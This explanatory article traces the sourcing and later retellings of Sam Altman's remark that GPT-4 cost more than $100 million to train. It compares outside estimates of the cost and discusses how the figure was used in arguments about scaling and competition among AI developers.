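# Sam Altman's remark that GPT-4 cost "more than $100 million" to train

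## What did Altman say about GPT-4's cost, and how do we know?

On 13 April 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, took questions at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Someone asked whether it had cost $100 million to train GPT-4, the model OpenAI had released a month earlier. Altman said it had cost more. "More than $100 million" has since become the standard public figure for the cost of training a leading AI model, although OpenAI has never said what the figure covers.

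### GPT-4 and the price of training

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023 and offered it to paying users of its chatbot, ChatGPT, while the free version kept using an older model, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 is one of several models that have run inside ChatGPT, though people often treat the two as the same thing. OpenAI retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025 and from its service for software developers in October 2026.

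A language model consists mainly of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. A computer sets these numbers during a training run. It takes a passage from a huge collection of text, predicts the next word or word fragment, compares the prediction with the real passage, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more probable. It then repeats this with other passages. In a second, much smaller stage, OpenAI used people's judgments of GPT-4's answers to make the model more useful and less likely to help with harmful requests.

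Each of those corrections requires arithmetic across the model's parameters, and a single chip would need lifetimes to do all of it for a model of GPT-4's class. Developers therefore link thousands of specialised chips, mostly Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), and run them in parallel. A 2025 Reuters report carried by CTV News described training costs as the expense of running such a cluster for weeks or months. One H100, then Nvidia's latest chip, cost up to $30,603, according to *The End of the Giant AI Models Era* (Khare, 2023).

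Computing for training is usually priced by the chip-hour, which is one chip working for one hour. A thousand chips running for thirty days use 720,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.44 million at an illustrative rent of two dollars per chip-hour. That covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. Developers also run experiments and have failed attempts before it, and *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing as the final run alone. Researchers' pay is an additional cost. What a model "cost to train" could mean any of these sums, or even the purchase price of the chips, and the paper's estimates for GPT-4 range from $40 million to $800 million depending on which is meant.

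OpenAI had published almost nothing that outsiders could use to estimate GPT-4's training cost. In the model's technical report, the company withheld its size, architecture, hardware and amount of computing, citing competition and safety. Fortune (2023) reported the reaction in launch week, including a joke by Ben Schmidt of the firm Nomic AI that OpenAI was no longer open. According to The Decoder's *Large language models*, OpenAI had disclosed the parameter count of every earlier model. The news site Semafor reported that GPT-4 had one trillion parameters, but no other source confirmed the figure, and Semafor's journalist would not discuss its source. Even a brief remark about cost from the chief executive was therefore more informative than it would have been for GPT-3.

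### The exchange at MIT

The event was about AI in business and part of a series called Imagination in Action, and Altman joined by video livestream, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). Gizmodo reported that the interviewer was Lex Fridman, an AI researcher and podcaster.

The evidence suggests the event took place on 13 April, although some accounts date it to 14 April, the day the first news stories appeared. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023), published on Friday 14 April, places the remarks on Thursday. The Decoder reproduced a social-media post of 13 April that begins "Today at MIT", and a listing of the event video on aivids.dgte.pro gives the same date. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) quotes WIRED as saying that Altman had spoken "late last week",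 which is also consistent with the 13th.

In those first stories, SiliconANGLE and The Decoder covered a three-week-old open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Altman's statement that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. Neither mentioned money. The cost remark spread from a slightly later WIRED article, *OpenAI’s CEO Says the Age of Giant AI Models Is Already Over*, which was mainly about Altman's view that progress would no longer come from making models bigger.

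Kundu gives the clearest retelling of the exchange in *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, an article on the technology site TechSpot that draws on WIRED for some of its facts. Kundu wrote that people had speculated the cost was $100 million and that OpenAI had not confirmed it. When asked about it at MIT, according to Kundu, Altman said the true cost was higher but did not elaborate.

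So the questioner supplied the number, and Altman said only that the cost was higher. His answer would fit a cost of $101 million or $400 million. If the questioner had said $50 million, people might now be quoting "more than $50 million" with the same confidence. Altman also didn't say whether "training," the questioner's word, meant only the final training run or included everything that led up to it.

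It is unclear where the questioner got $100 million. Kundu's word "speculation" implies that the number was already going around, but Kundu didn't say who had speculated or where. The number may have come from an article, industry talk or someone's own arithmetic. If it was a careful estimate, Altman's reply corrected it. But we can infer little from "more than that" about how far the cost exceeded $100 million if the questioner had merely picked a large round number.

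Altman's exact words are also uncertain. Kundu paraphrased the answer without quoting any of it, and even where reporters did quote Altman that day, their versions differ. Landymore's *CEO of OpenAI Says Making Models Bigger Is Already Played Out* quotes WIRED's version of the best-known sentence, about the end of an era of "these, like, giant, giant models", while TechCrunch, which also covered the event, printed "these giant models". The difference is harmless and probably arose only because one reporter tidied up his speech, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact wording of the much shorter answer about cost.

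Footage of the event exists. Besides the video listing, ForkLog's *Sam Altman disputes reports that GPT-5 is being trained* embeds a YouTube clip titled "Sam Altman and Lex Fridman Round 2". However, it is not certain that either video includes the exchange about cost, and there seems to be no published transcript of it. The press accounts don't identify who asked about the cost, and they differ on who asked about the open letter: Gizmodo credited Fridman, while ForkLog credited an attendee. For now the remark rests on journalists' reports, which agree on the main point but are not independent, since several writers worked from WIRED's article or from each other's.

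### How the wording changed

Within a week, Fortune had reported the figure without "more than". On 18 April Meyer (2023) wrote in a Fortune newsletter, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, that GPT-4's training "reportedly cost $100 million". Meyer took Altman's words from TechCrunch and the argument about cost from VentureBeat, so Fortune's readers had the event at second hand at best. "Reportedly" was a fair warning about the sourcing, but readers could not tell from it that Altman was supposed to have said the cost was higher than $100 million.

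A day later, Khare also reported a figure of over $100 million, but wrote that Altman had given it as the cost of training ChatGPT. The question at MIT was about GPT-4. ChatGPT had launched in November 2022 on GPT-3.5, months before GPT-4 came out, so a reader could easily conclude that the chatbot's original, much older model had cost that much.

An essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten about Altman's wish to raise $7 trillion later repeated the figure without "more than" and without its source. It listed training costs of $40,000 for GPT-2, $4 million for GPT-3, and $100 million for GPT-4. The essay opens with a warning that its numbers are very rough, and they may have been good enough to give a sense of scale. But dividing the last two gives a 25-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and if GPT-4 really cost more than $100 million and the GPT-3 figure is right, the increase was larger by an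 unknown amount.

In April 2024, Meyer (2024) wrote in the Fortune article *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* that Altman had "vaguely pegged" the cost at "more than" $100 million. This wording again presented the figure as a minimum and fairly described how much Altman had committed to. Meyer added that companies such as OpenAI and Google do not disclose their precise training costs.

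### Reuters and "much more"

The most puzzling version of the remark appeared more than two years after the event, in a September 2025 Reuters report that compared the training costs of the Chinese developer DeepSeek with OpenAI's. According to the text that CTV News carried, Altman said in 2023 that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million. GPT-4 is a foundation model (the more usual term), which is a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

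This differs from the MIT exchange in that a general phrase replaces GPT-4 and "more" becomes "much more". Reuters put both phrases in quotation marks and gave the year but not the occasion. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* then changed the claim a little more, to the cost of training OpenAI's "foundation models", a plural that could mean each of several models or all of them together.

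Altman may have said this somewhere else in 2023. A news agency does not normally put words in quotation marks without a source, and an editor would not invent "foundational", which sounds like a speaker's slip. The nearest known match is from June 2023. *'Not possible to build AI with $10 mn'* (Mathew, 2025) recounts that Altman told an audience in India it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI "on training foundation models". That discussion was about a budget of $10 million, though, and Mathew's account does not mention $100 million. Alternatively, someone may have merged the Indian remark with the one from MIT and added "much" by mistake. That would explain the odd combination of words, but it is a guess.

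None of the 2023 accounts of the MIT event by Kundu, Meyer or Khare has "much more", or anything stronger than "more". Until an original source turns up, the Reuters wording is poor evidence about GPT-4 in particular, and quoting it as Altman's answer at MIT would be a mistake. "Much more" would rule out a cost just over $100 million, which "more than $100 million" allows.

### Stanford, a year later

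Altman faced a similar question at a Stanford University seminar in late April 2024, and this time there is a transcript. Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]* (2024) records the seminar. The interviewer, Ravi Belani, a lecturer in management science, had heard that "ChatGPT 3" cost $100 million and that GPT-4 cost $400 million with ten times the parameters. He invited Altman to correct the numbers, but Altman did not. Belani then moved on and asked whether the cost would keep growing with each new model. Altman answered "Yes," and when Belani asked whether it would grow multiplicatively, he said "Probably."

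Altman's failure to correct Belani is not good evidence that GPT-4 cost $400 million. Altman also let Belani apply the $100 million figure to GPT-3. The cloud company Lambda had suggested a training cost of a little over $4.6 million for that model, as Meyer noted that same month, so Belani's figure was more than twenty times as high. It is far more likely that Altman was not checking the interviewer's sums than that OpenAI spent vastly more on GPT-3 than outsiders thought.

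Altman showed little interest in OpenAI's finances. He told the students that someone more business-minded at the company probably worried about the spending, and that it did not matter whether OpenAI burned $500 million a year or $50 billion, so long as it eventually created more value than that and could pay its bills. Tom's Guide reproduced a 26 April post about the talk, so people were discussing it before Stanford published the recording on 1 May.

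The following day Altman was at MIT again, in person this time, for a public conversation with the university's president, Sally Kornbluth, in Kresge Auditorium. MIT News' *President Sally Kornbluth and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discuss the future* covers bias, privacy, energy use and jobs, but does not mention GPT-4's cost. The two events are easy to confuse because both involved Altman and MIT, and video and photographs of the second are easier to find. A citation that dates the $100 million remark to May 2024, or places it in the conversation with Kornbluth, refers to the wrong event.

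## What could the figure include, and do outside estimates agree with it?

"The cost of training" can mean at least four sums, and researchers have estimated each of them for GPT-4. Two cover only the final training run. The amortised cost is the share of the hardware's value that the run used up, plus electricity, and the cloud-price cost is what the same chip-hours would have cost to rent. The other two are the development cost of the whole project and the acquisition cost of the hardware.

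Most of the published figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Ben Cottier and Robi Rahman of Epoch AI led the cost estimates in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, then extended that work in the paper by Cottier and colleagues.

| Meaning | What it counts | Estimate for GPT-4 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost | Value the hardware lost during the final run, plus electricity | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues |
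| Cloud-price cost | Chip-hours of the final run at rental prices | $78 million | Stanford HAI |
| Development cost | Hardware use for experiments and training, electricity, research staff | $90 million for hardware alone, roughly $140–190 million in all | Cottier and colleagues; total calculated from their percentages |
| Acquisition cost | Buying the whole cluster | $800 million | Cottier and colleagues |

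Altman's "more than $100 million" is above both central estimates for the final run and below the other two totals. Stanford HAI printed his figure and the $78 million estimate on the same page. The chart there gives the estimate as $78,352,034, which is far more precise than the method allows. Fortune (2024) noted that the estimate was slightly lower than some earlier ones.

### How the estimates work

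Every estimate starts from chip-hours. When researchers don't know the number of chips or the length of the run, they can calculate chip-hours by dividing the total FLOP (arithmetic operations used in training) by the number of operations each chip actually performed per hour.

The cloud-price method then needs only an hourly rental price. The Epoch researchers collected old price lists from cloud companies and matched each model to its developer's likely provider, which for OpenAI was Microsoft. They used the rate for customers who commit to three years because it seemed closest to what a developer would pay. Quotes they had requested from providers suggested that large customers pay well below the list price.

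Cottier and colleagues begin the amortised method by working out the cost of one chip, including its share of the server and network. For Nvidia's A100, which OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4, they multiply the chip's price by 1.66 to cover the rest of the server and by about 1.23 to cover the network.

They then reduce this price for age. Newer chips offer more computing per dollar, so older ones lose value, and the paper puts the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, which gives:

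Starting value = purchase price × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available)

A chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year and 52% after two. The last step charges the training run for the value that the chips lose while it lasts:

Amortised cost ≈ starting value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is the annual rate of loss (0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10). The formula is a straight-line approximation. It would charge a year-long run 32% of the starting value instead of 28%, but the error is small for a run of a few months.

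Electricity made up 2% to 6% of the total cost across the four models whose development the researchers studied in detail. They estimate it by multiplying the hardware's rated power by the fraction it draws in practice (75% for GPUs), an allowance for cooling and power distribution, the chip-hours, and the industrial price of electricity.

The paper estimates the cost of the whole development by multiplying the cost of the final run by 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2. The evidence for this multiplier is thin but fairly consistent. The developers of OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. For BLOOM, a large open model, about 63% of the computing went to smaller versions. OpenAI used at least 14% of GPT-3's computing outside the main run. The true share was almost certainly higher, because that figure counts only the smaller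 models OpenAI described, not failures or other experiments. Multiplying the $40 million for GPT-4's final run by 2.2 gives $88 million, close to the paper's $90 million for hardware.

Estimates of staff costs involve more guesswork. OpenAI credited 284 contributors to GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues assume that a typical contributor spent a fifth of full-time hours on the model and cost $330,000 a year, including shares in the company, which comes to about $19 million a year. In the four models they examined (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra), staff made up 29–49% of development cost and hardware 47–64%. If GPT-4's hardware cost $90 million, its total cost was between about $140 million and $190 million. The total was probably below the top of that range, because the highest staff share was Gemini Ultra's, which the researchers consider unusual.

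None of these methods counts everything. They leave out the data centre building, its operating staff and the cost of acquiring training data.

### A worked example

OpenAI has not released figures for GPT-4's chips and training time, so the usual ones come from a leak. Patel and Wong (2023) wrote in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a July 2023 article for subscribers to the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, that they had gathered details of GPT-4 from many sources. A summary then circulated outside the paywall, and one repost, *GPT-4 Tokens*, includes the numbers needed for the calculation.

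| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 25,000 A100s | Leak |
| Length of the run | 90 to 100 days | Leak |
| Total computing | About 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP | Leak |
| Share of the chips' top speed achieved | 32–36% | Leak |
| Rent per chip-hour | $1 | Assumption in the leaked summary |
| Price of one A100 | $15,000 in 2020 | Price data in the paper |
| End of training | August 2022 | OpenAI's technical report |

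Running 25,000 chips for 90 days takes 54 million chip-hours, and 100 days takes 60 million. At $1 per chip-hour, the final run would have cost $54 million to $60 million. The leaked summary gives about $63 million, which The Decoder also reported. That figure would require 105 days or slightly more chips.

The FLOP total gives almost exactly the same number of chip-hours as the chip count. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in the number format common in training. At 32–36% of that speed, 2.15 × 10^25 operations take between 53 and 60 million chip-hours. The leaked numbers are therefore consistent with each other, but this doesn't show that they are true, because whoever compiled them may have calculated one from the others.

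The cost of GPT-4's final run depends heavily on the hourly rent for each chip. SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall*, published in January 2023, put the baseline cost of an A100 in a large cluster at about $1.50 an hour, based on surveys of companies. That would raise the cost of the final run to $81–90 million. Divided by the leaked chip-hours, Stanford HAI's estimate of $78 million comes to between $1.31 and $1.45 an hour. If the rent was above $1.85 an hour, the final run alone would have cost more than $100 million.

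The same inputs roughly reproduce the paper's other estimates. With its share of server and network, a $15,000 A100 comes to about $30,600, and 25,000 of them cost $766 million, close to the $800 million acquisition cost. Buyers were receiving A100s by about August 2020. If the run began in May 2022, the chips were 1.75 years old and were worth 57% of their original value, or about $17,400 each. At 57 million chip-hours, the middle of the range, the formula gives a loss in value of about $36 million during the run. Adding electricity brings the total close to $40 million.

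These estimates are less independent than they look. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) say in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that the Epoch team used credible third-party reporting where a developer had disclosed nothing. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, a later Epoch article by Lee (2025), still gives GPT-4's training time as 90 to 100 days, the same range as the leak. If the leaked chip count or duration is wrong, the estimates are probably all wrong in the same direction.

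### Does Altman's answer fit?

Even on the narrowest reading, the estimates do not rule out Altman's figure. Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate for the amortised cost of a model trained on GPUs, which for GPT-4 is roughly $12 million to $160 million. A cost above $100 million, more than 2.5 times the central estimate, is unlikely but well within that range. If the errors are log-normally distributed, as most of the paper's inputs are, the chance of a cost that high is roughly one in seven.

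The cloud-price estimate would need a much smaller error, of less than 30%, to reach $100 million. The paper's checks suggest that errors of this size are normal. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B recorded 793.5 hours of training at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud method had given $1.5 million and the amortised method only $700,000. If the cloud method underestimated GPT-4's cost by the same proportion, the true figure would be about $103 million. For BLOOM, though, the cloud method gave about $2 million, while the final run probably cost about $1.2 million.

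If Altman meant the broader cost of developing GPT-4, his answer fits the central estimate, which is well above $100 million once experiments and staff are included. The estimate stays above $100 million, at about $118–148 million, if staff costs count only salaries and benefits, not shares. This total could still be too high because it depends on the uncertain hardware estimate.

The amortised method describes the costs of a company that owns its chips, and OpenAI mostly didn't. Epoch AI found that even in 2024 OpenAI owned no significant amount of computing hardware and relied on Microsoft's data centres. If the arrangement was similar in 2022, Microsoft bore the chips' loss in value, and OpenAI's cost was whatever Microsoft charged. Altman would plausibly have had that bill in mind when asked about training costs. Public rental prices are a poor guide to it because OpenAI, as a close partner,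 may have negotiated special terms.

### Charging GPT-4 for the whole cluster

There is also a case for a much higher figure, around half a billion dollars, based on the money a company must commit before it can train such a model. Renting the chips for GPT-4's final run might have cost about $60 million, but only at rates that require a commitment of several years. A customer who signs such a contract pays for most of the chips' useful life, much as a buyer would, and cannot end it after three months having spent only $60 million.

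Leaked projections of OpenAI's spending point to a similar amount. For 2022, the year it trained GPT-4, the company expected to spend $416 million on computing and data and $89 million on staff, a total of $506 million. The hardware calculation gives a similar result. 25,000 A100s at $15,000 each cost $375 million, and if chips make up 70% of a cluster's price, the whole cluster costs about $536 million. The paper's acquisition cost is higher mainly because its allowances for servers and networking imply that chips are only about half of the price.

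The chips still worked when GPT-4 was finished, so the model need not be charged their full price. Suppose a company buys $375 million worth of chips, uses them for nine months of experiments and training, and then uses them for another nine months to serve customers. It could reasonably charge the model for half, or about $188 million. OpenAI's 2022 budget also covered other research and the running of its existing products, so GPT-4 can't have accounted for all of it.

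In practice, reusing the chips is less straightforward than this calculation implies. Customer demand doesn't fill a training cluster as soon as training ends, and a company that sells its chips may be unable to buy new ones when it needs them. The resale value also depends partly on whether large models are profitable, which nobody could be sure of in 2022. Half a billion dollars is a fair estimate of what OpenAI and Microsoft had to risk to produce GPT-4, but it is too high as an estimate of what GPT-4 itself used up.

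### How small the final run can be

More recent figures show how much a cost estimate depends on whether it covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that 9.6% of this, or about $500 million, went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

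The $5 billion is partly an estimate. Press reports, based on documents OpenAI had shown investors, gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and doubled the $1 billion. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, Epoch AI assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. The one-tenth share is approximate because these ranges are wide.

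Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, provided firmer data on total spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu combined the companies' filings with estimates of the computing used to train each released model, and calculated that final training runs took 22.6% of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the research on those models.

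Multiplying the cost of GPT-4's final run by ten on this basis would be a mistake, because the 2024 share compares final runs with all of the company's research, including work unrelated to the models it released. The 1.2–4 multiplier is meant to cover only the computing behind one model. OpenAI may also have done relatively less experimentation in 2022. The $63 million in the leak is about 15% of the $416 million OpenAI expected to spend on computing and data that year, some of which went on serving customers.

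The two definitions can rank models differently. OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, so GPT-5 would count as the cheaper model if only final runs were compared. But Epoch AI considers it likely that GPT-5 took more computing to develop once experiments are included, which would probably make it the more expensive project overall.

Staff remain a large expense at the companies that publish accounts. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research computing in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in the first half of the year. Staff made up 25% of this combined spending at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai. Both shares are a little below the range that Cottier and colleagues found for GPT-4 and the three other models, even though the companies' accounts cover all employees, not just researchers.

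### What OpenAI would have to disclose

OpenAI could settle what Altman meant by saying whether the figure covered only the final training run or the whole project, and whether it included salaries. To check the figure, outsiders would need to know the chip-hours of the final run and the hourly rate OpenAI paid Microsoft, which would show whether that run alone cost more than $100 million. To check the full development cost, they would also need to know the computing used for GPT-4's experiments, failed runs and later fine-tuning, the staff time, and any payments for data.

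A stock-market listing might not produce these numbers. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their total research computing for each period, but Denain and Wu still had to estimate the cost of individual models. To cover GPT-4's final run, OpenAI's accounts would have to go back to at least 2022 and list that run separately from everything else the company was training at the time.

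## How has the figure been used in arguments about scaling and about who can afford to compete?

Within days of the MIT event, reporters cited the cost of training to explain another remark Altman made there, that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending. Later writers used the $100 million figure to project the cost of future models, or as evidence that only a few companies could afford to build them.

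### The end of giant models

According to Meyer (2023), Altman said OpenAI cared about capability, not parameter count, and would happily use a smaller model, or several small ones together, if that worked better. It was VentureBeat that blamed cost, while acknowledging that Altman "did not cite it directly". Its article cites the price of Nvidia's chips and a remark by Ronen Dar of the computing company Run AI that a leading model can need hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, but it never mentions the $100 million figure.

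Aidan Gomez, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Cohere, gave VentureBeat a different explanation. He said the field had noticed over the past year that "we may have made models larger than necessary". Gomez did not name the research, but a 2022 result is consistent with his claim. According to a September 2023 review by the UK government's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), researchers beat a model of 280 billion parameters with one of 70 billion by training the smaller model on more text.

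Gomez's explanation is closer to what Altman said. Altman compared the interest in parameter counts to the race for gigahertz among chipmakers in the 1990s and 2000s, when everyone wanted to point to a big number. Gomez's explanation also has different implications for cost, because a company could stop adding parameters and still spend more on each new model. The arithmetic in a training run grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so a model with a quarter of the parameters and four times the text costs about the same to train.

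By the following year Altman was publicly enthusiastic about scale. According to Axios' *AI's "bigger is better" faith begins to dim* (2024), he wrote that deep learning got "predictably better with scale" at a time when Google and Anthropic were having setbacks with their next models. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model yet, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives two different costs for it. The main text gives about $200 million for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, while a footnote puts the cost slightly below the roughly $500 million for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI.

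GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and probably took less computing to train. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI got more for its money from post-training, the later stage that refines a model's answers. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training. New methods of teaching models to reason then allowed developers to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, which uses round numbers, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match one that had previously needed $200 million of pre-training and the same post-training. The $22 million total is not an estimate of what GPT-5 cost.

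For a while, Altman's prediction held up fairly well. Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 were trained with less than three times as much computing power. The largest training runs kept growing, but the added scale didn't always produce much better models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Epoch AI expected the pause to be temporary and thought GPT-6, then about a year away, would probably take more computing power than GPT-4.5.

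Total spending on computing kept rising. Anthropic spent $433 million on it in 2023 and nearly $10 billion, or more than $100 million a day, in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. These totals include experiments and serving customers, so they can't be compared directly with the cost of training one model. But they make it hard to believe that OpenAI turned away from giant models because it was running out of money for computing.

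According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, Altman told an audience at Stanford in 2026 that betting against the scaling of language models felt "quite misguided". This contradicts the popular reading of his remark at MIT, that OpenAI had given up on scaling, but not necessarily the remark itself, which was about parameter counts.

### Extending the curve

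Scott Alexander made the best-known projection from the $100 million figure in the 2024 Astral Codex Ten essay on Altman's wish to raise $7 trillion. On Alexander's numbers, training costs had risen 100-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 25-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. For GPT-5 he used an "extremely unreliable" estimate of $2.5 billion, another 25-fold increase. He then took 30 as a typical multiple:

GPT-6: $2.5 billion × 30 = $75 billion

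GPT-7: $75 billion × 30 = $2.25 trillion, which he rounded to $2 trillion

Altman's figure matters less to this projection than it seems to. If GPT-4 had cost $200 million, the cost would have risen 50-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 12.5-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the total growth from GPT-2 to GPT-5 would be the same. The projection starts from the $2.5 billion figure for GPT-5, the weakest number in the series. The assumed multiple of 30 matters even more because it is applied twice. GPT-7 would cost about $1.6 trillion with a multiple of 25 and $4 trillion with a multiple of 40, which is closer to the geometric average of the three earlier steps.

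The $2.5 billion now looks far too high for a final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5, and even its higher estimate for that model is a little under $500 million. Replacing the $2.5 billion with $500 million in Alexander's series lowers the average increase per generation to about 23-fold and the projected cost of GPT-7 to about $270 billion. Alexander did warn that OpenAI might name a smaller advance as if it were a new generation, and said his numbers were for models a full generation ahead, whatever their names.

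Cottier and colleagues did not use Altman's figure. They started from their own $40 million estimate of the amortised cost of GPT-4's final run, and from the growth they had measured among the most compute-intensive models since 2016, which was 2.4-fold a year. From GPT-4's release to the start of 2027 is about 3.8 years:

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

Their 90% range for the growth rate is 2.0 to 2.9. Applying its two ends, and then starting from $100 million instead, gives these results for the start of 2027:

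| Growth per year | Starting from $40 million | Starting from $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0-fold | $0.6 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 2.4-fold | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 2.9-fold | $2.3 billion | $5.7 billion |

Starting from Altman's figure multiplies every result by 2.5, about the same as adding one year of growth. The uncertainty in the growth rate makes a fourfold difference over the same period, and that difference increases with every further year. If Altman was including experiments and salaries, the right-hand column also mixes two kinds of cost, because the growth rate describes only final runs.

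Alexander's $2 trillion and the paper's $1 billion conflict less than they seem to, because Alexander gave no dates. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, a 30-fold increase takes almost four years, so three such increases after GPT-4 would end in late 2034.

Training costs have so far grown about 2.0-fold a year, at the bottom of the paper's range and below its central projection of 2.4-fold. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's estimates of the most expensive training run up to July 2026 and finds that the record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, from $40 million to about $400 million. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have brought it to about $740 million. The amount of computing grew faster than its cost because newer chips do more work per dollar. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, the largest known run on its list, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 23 times the leaked total for GPT-4.

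Outsiders can estimate costs only for models they know enough about, so their estimates could miss a more expensive run. Still, some industry forecasts were clearly too high for the models with estimates. Fortune (2024) reported Altman's figure alongside predictions from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Cottier and colleagues cite as expecting a single run to cost close to $1 billion in 2024.

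Alexander thought OpenAI could not afford the $75 billion projected for GPT-6, and that even Microsoft or Google might have to commit about half their resources. OpenAI now has a computing budget that would cover that sum in about a year and a half at the 2026 rate. But that budget is spread over many models, experiments and customers, while the projection counted only one training run per generation.

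### Who can afford the frontier

Economists would typically expect few competitors in a business like this because training is a fixed cost, which a company pays once however many people use the model. A model that costs $100 million to train costs $100 per customer with a million customers and $1 with 100 million. If serving each extra customer is cheap, the largest company can charge the least, and a newcomer must become large quickly to compete.

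In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several. They gave GPT-4's training cost as over $100 million, citing The Economist rather than Altman. They did not think such costs would keep rivals out for long at the existing level of performance, and thought the same of the $1.2 billion that Microsoft had reportedly spent on a supercomputer for OpenAI. They expected the serious barrier to come with larger models. They also expected intense competition among models behind the frontier, partly because many more engineers can build them.

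The CMA's review used Altman's figure, citing WIRED, and said that OpenAI "reportedly spent over $100 million to develop GPT-4". "Develop" is broader than "train", the word in the question Altman was asked at MIT. The review also listed an estimated $4 million for Meta's LLaMA and $100 million for Megatron-Turing NLG, an earlier model from Microsoft and Nvidia, so GPT-4 may not have been the first model in that price range.

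The CMA was more cautious than Vipra and Korinek about what the costs meant for competition. It found that only a limited number of organisations could pay for training on their own, but that smaller companies were raising money. The French start-up Mistral AI had raised $113 million within four weeks of its founding, slightly more than the $100 million in Altman's remark. Chips could be harder to get than money. Few developers had a partnership with a large cloud company, which brought lower prices and priority when chips were scarce. Some developers told the CMA that such a partnership was "critically important".

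The CMA also disagreed with part of the monopoly argument. It pointed out that each answer from a model uses computing, so AI companies have a "non-negligible marginal cost", unlike some other digital businesses. This weakens the advantage of size, because a company with ten times as many users needs far more chips to serve them. But the CMA thought companies that owned cloud services probably paid less for that computing, which would favour the same few large firms.

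In September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear technical lead and OpenAI had most of the market. A year later, Korinek and Vipra (2024) found a market "in a state of flux", in stark contrast to the picture in their first draft. A training cost of $100 million had not protected OpenAI's lead. The field remained small, though, and Epoch AI counts five companies at the frontier of AI computing in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI.

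The $100 million figure also understates the capital a company needs if it wants to own its hardware. Cottier and colleagues recommend using the cost of acquiring the hardware to measure what a new entrant needs, and they estimate that cost at $800 million for GPT-4. They think a small number of developers might find it easier to coordinate on safety, but they worry about weak public oversight and the exclusion of academic researchers.

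### "Totally hopeless"

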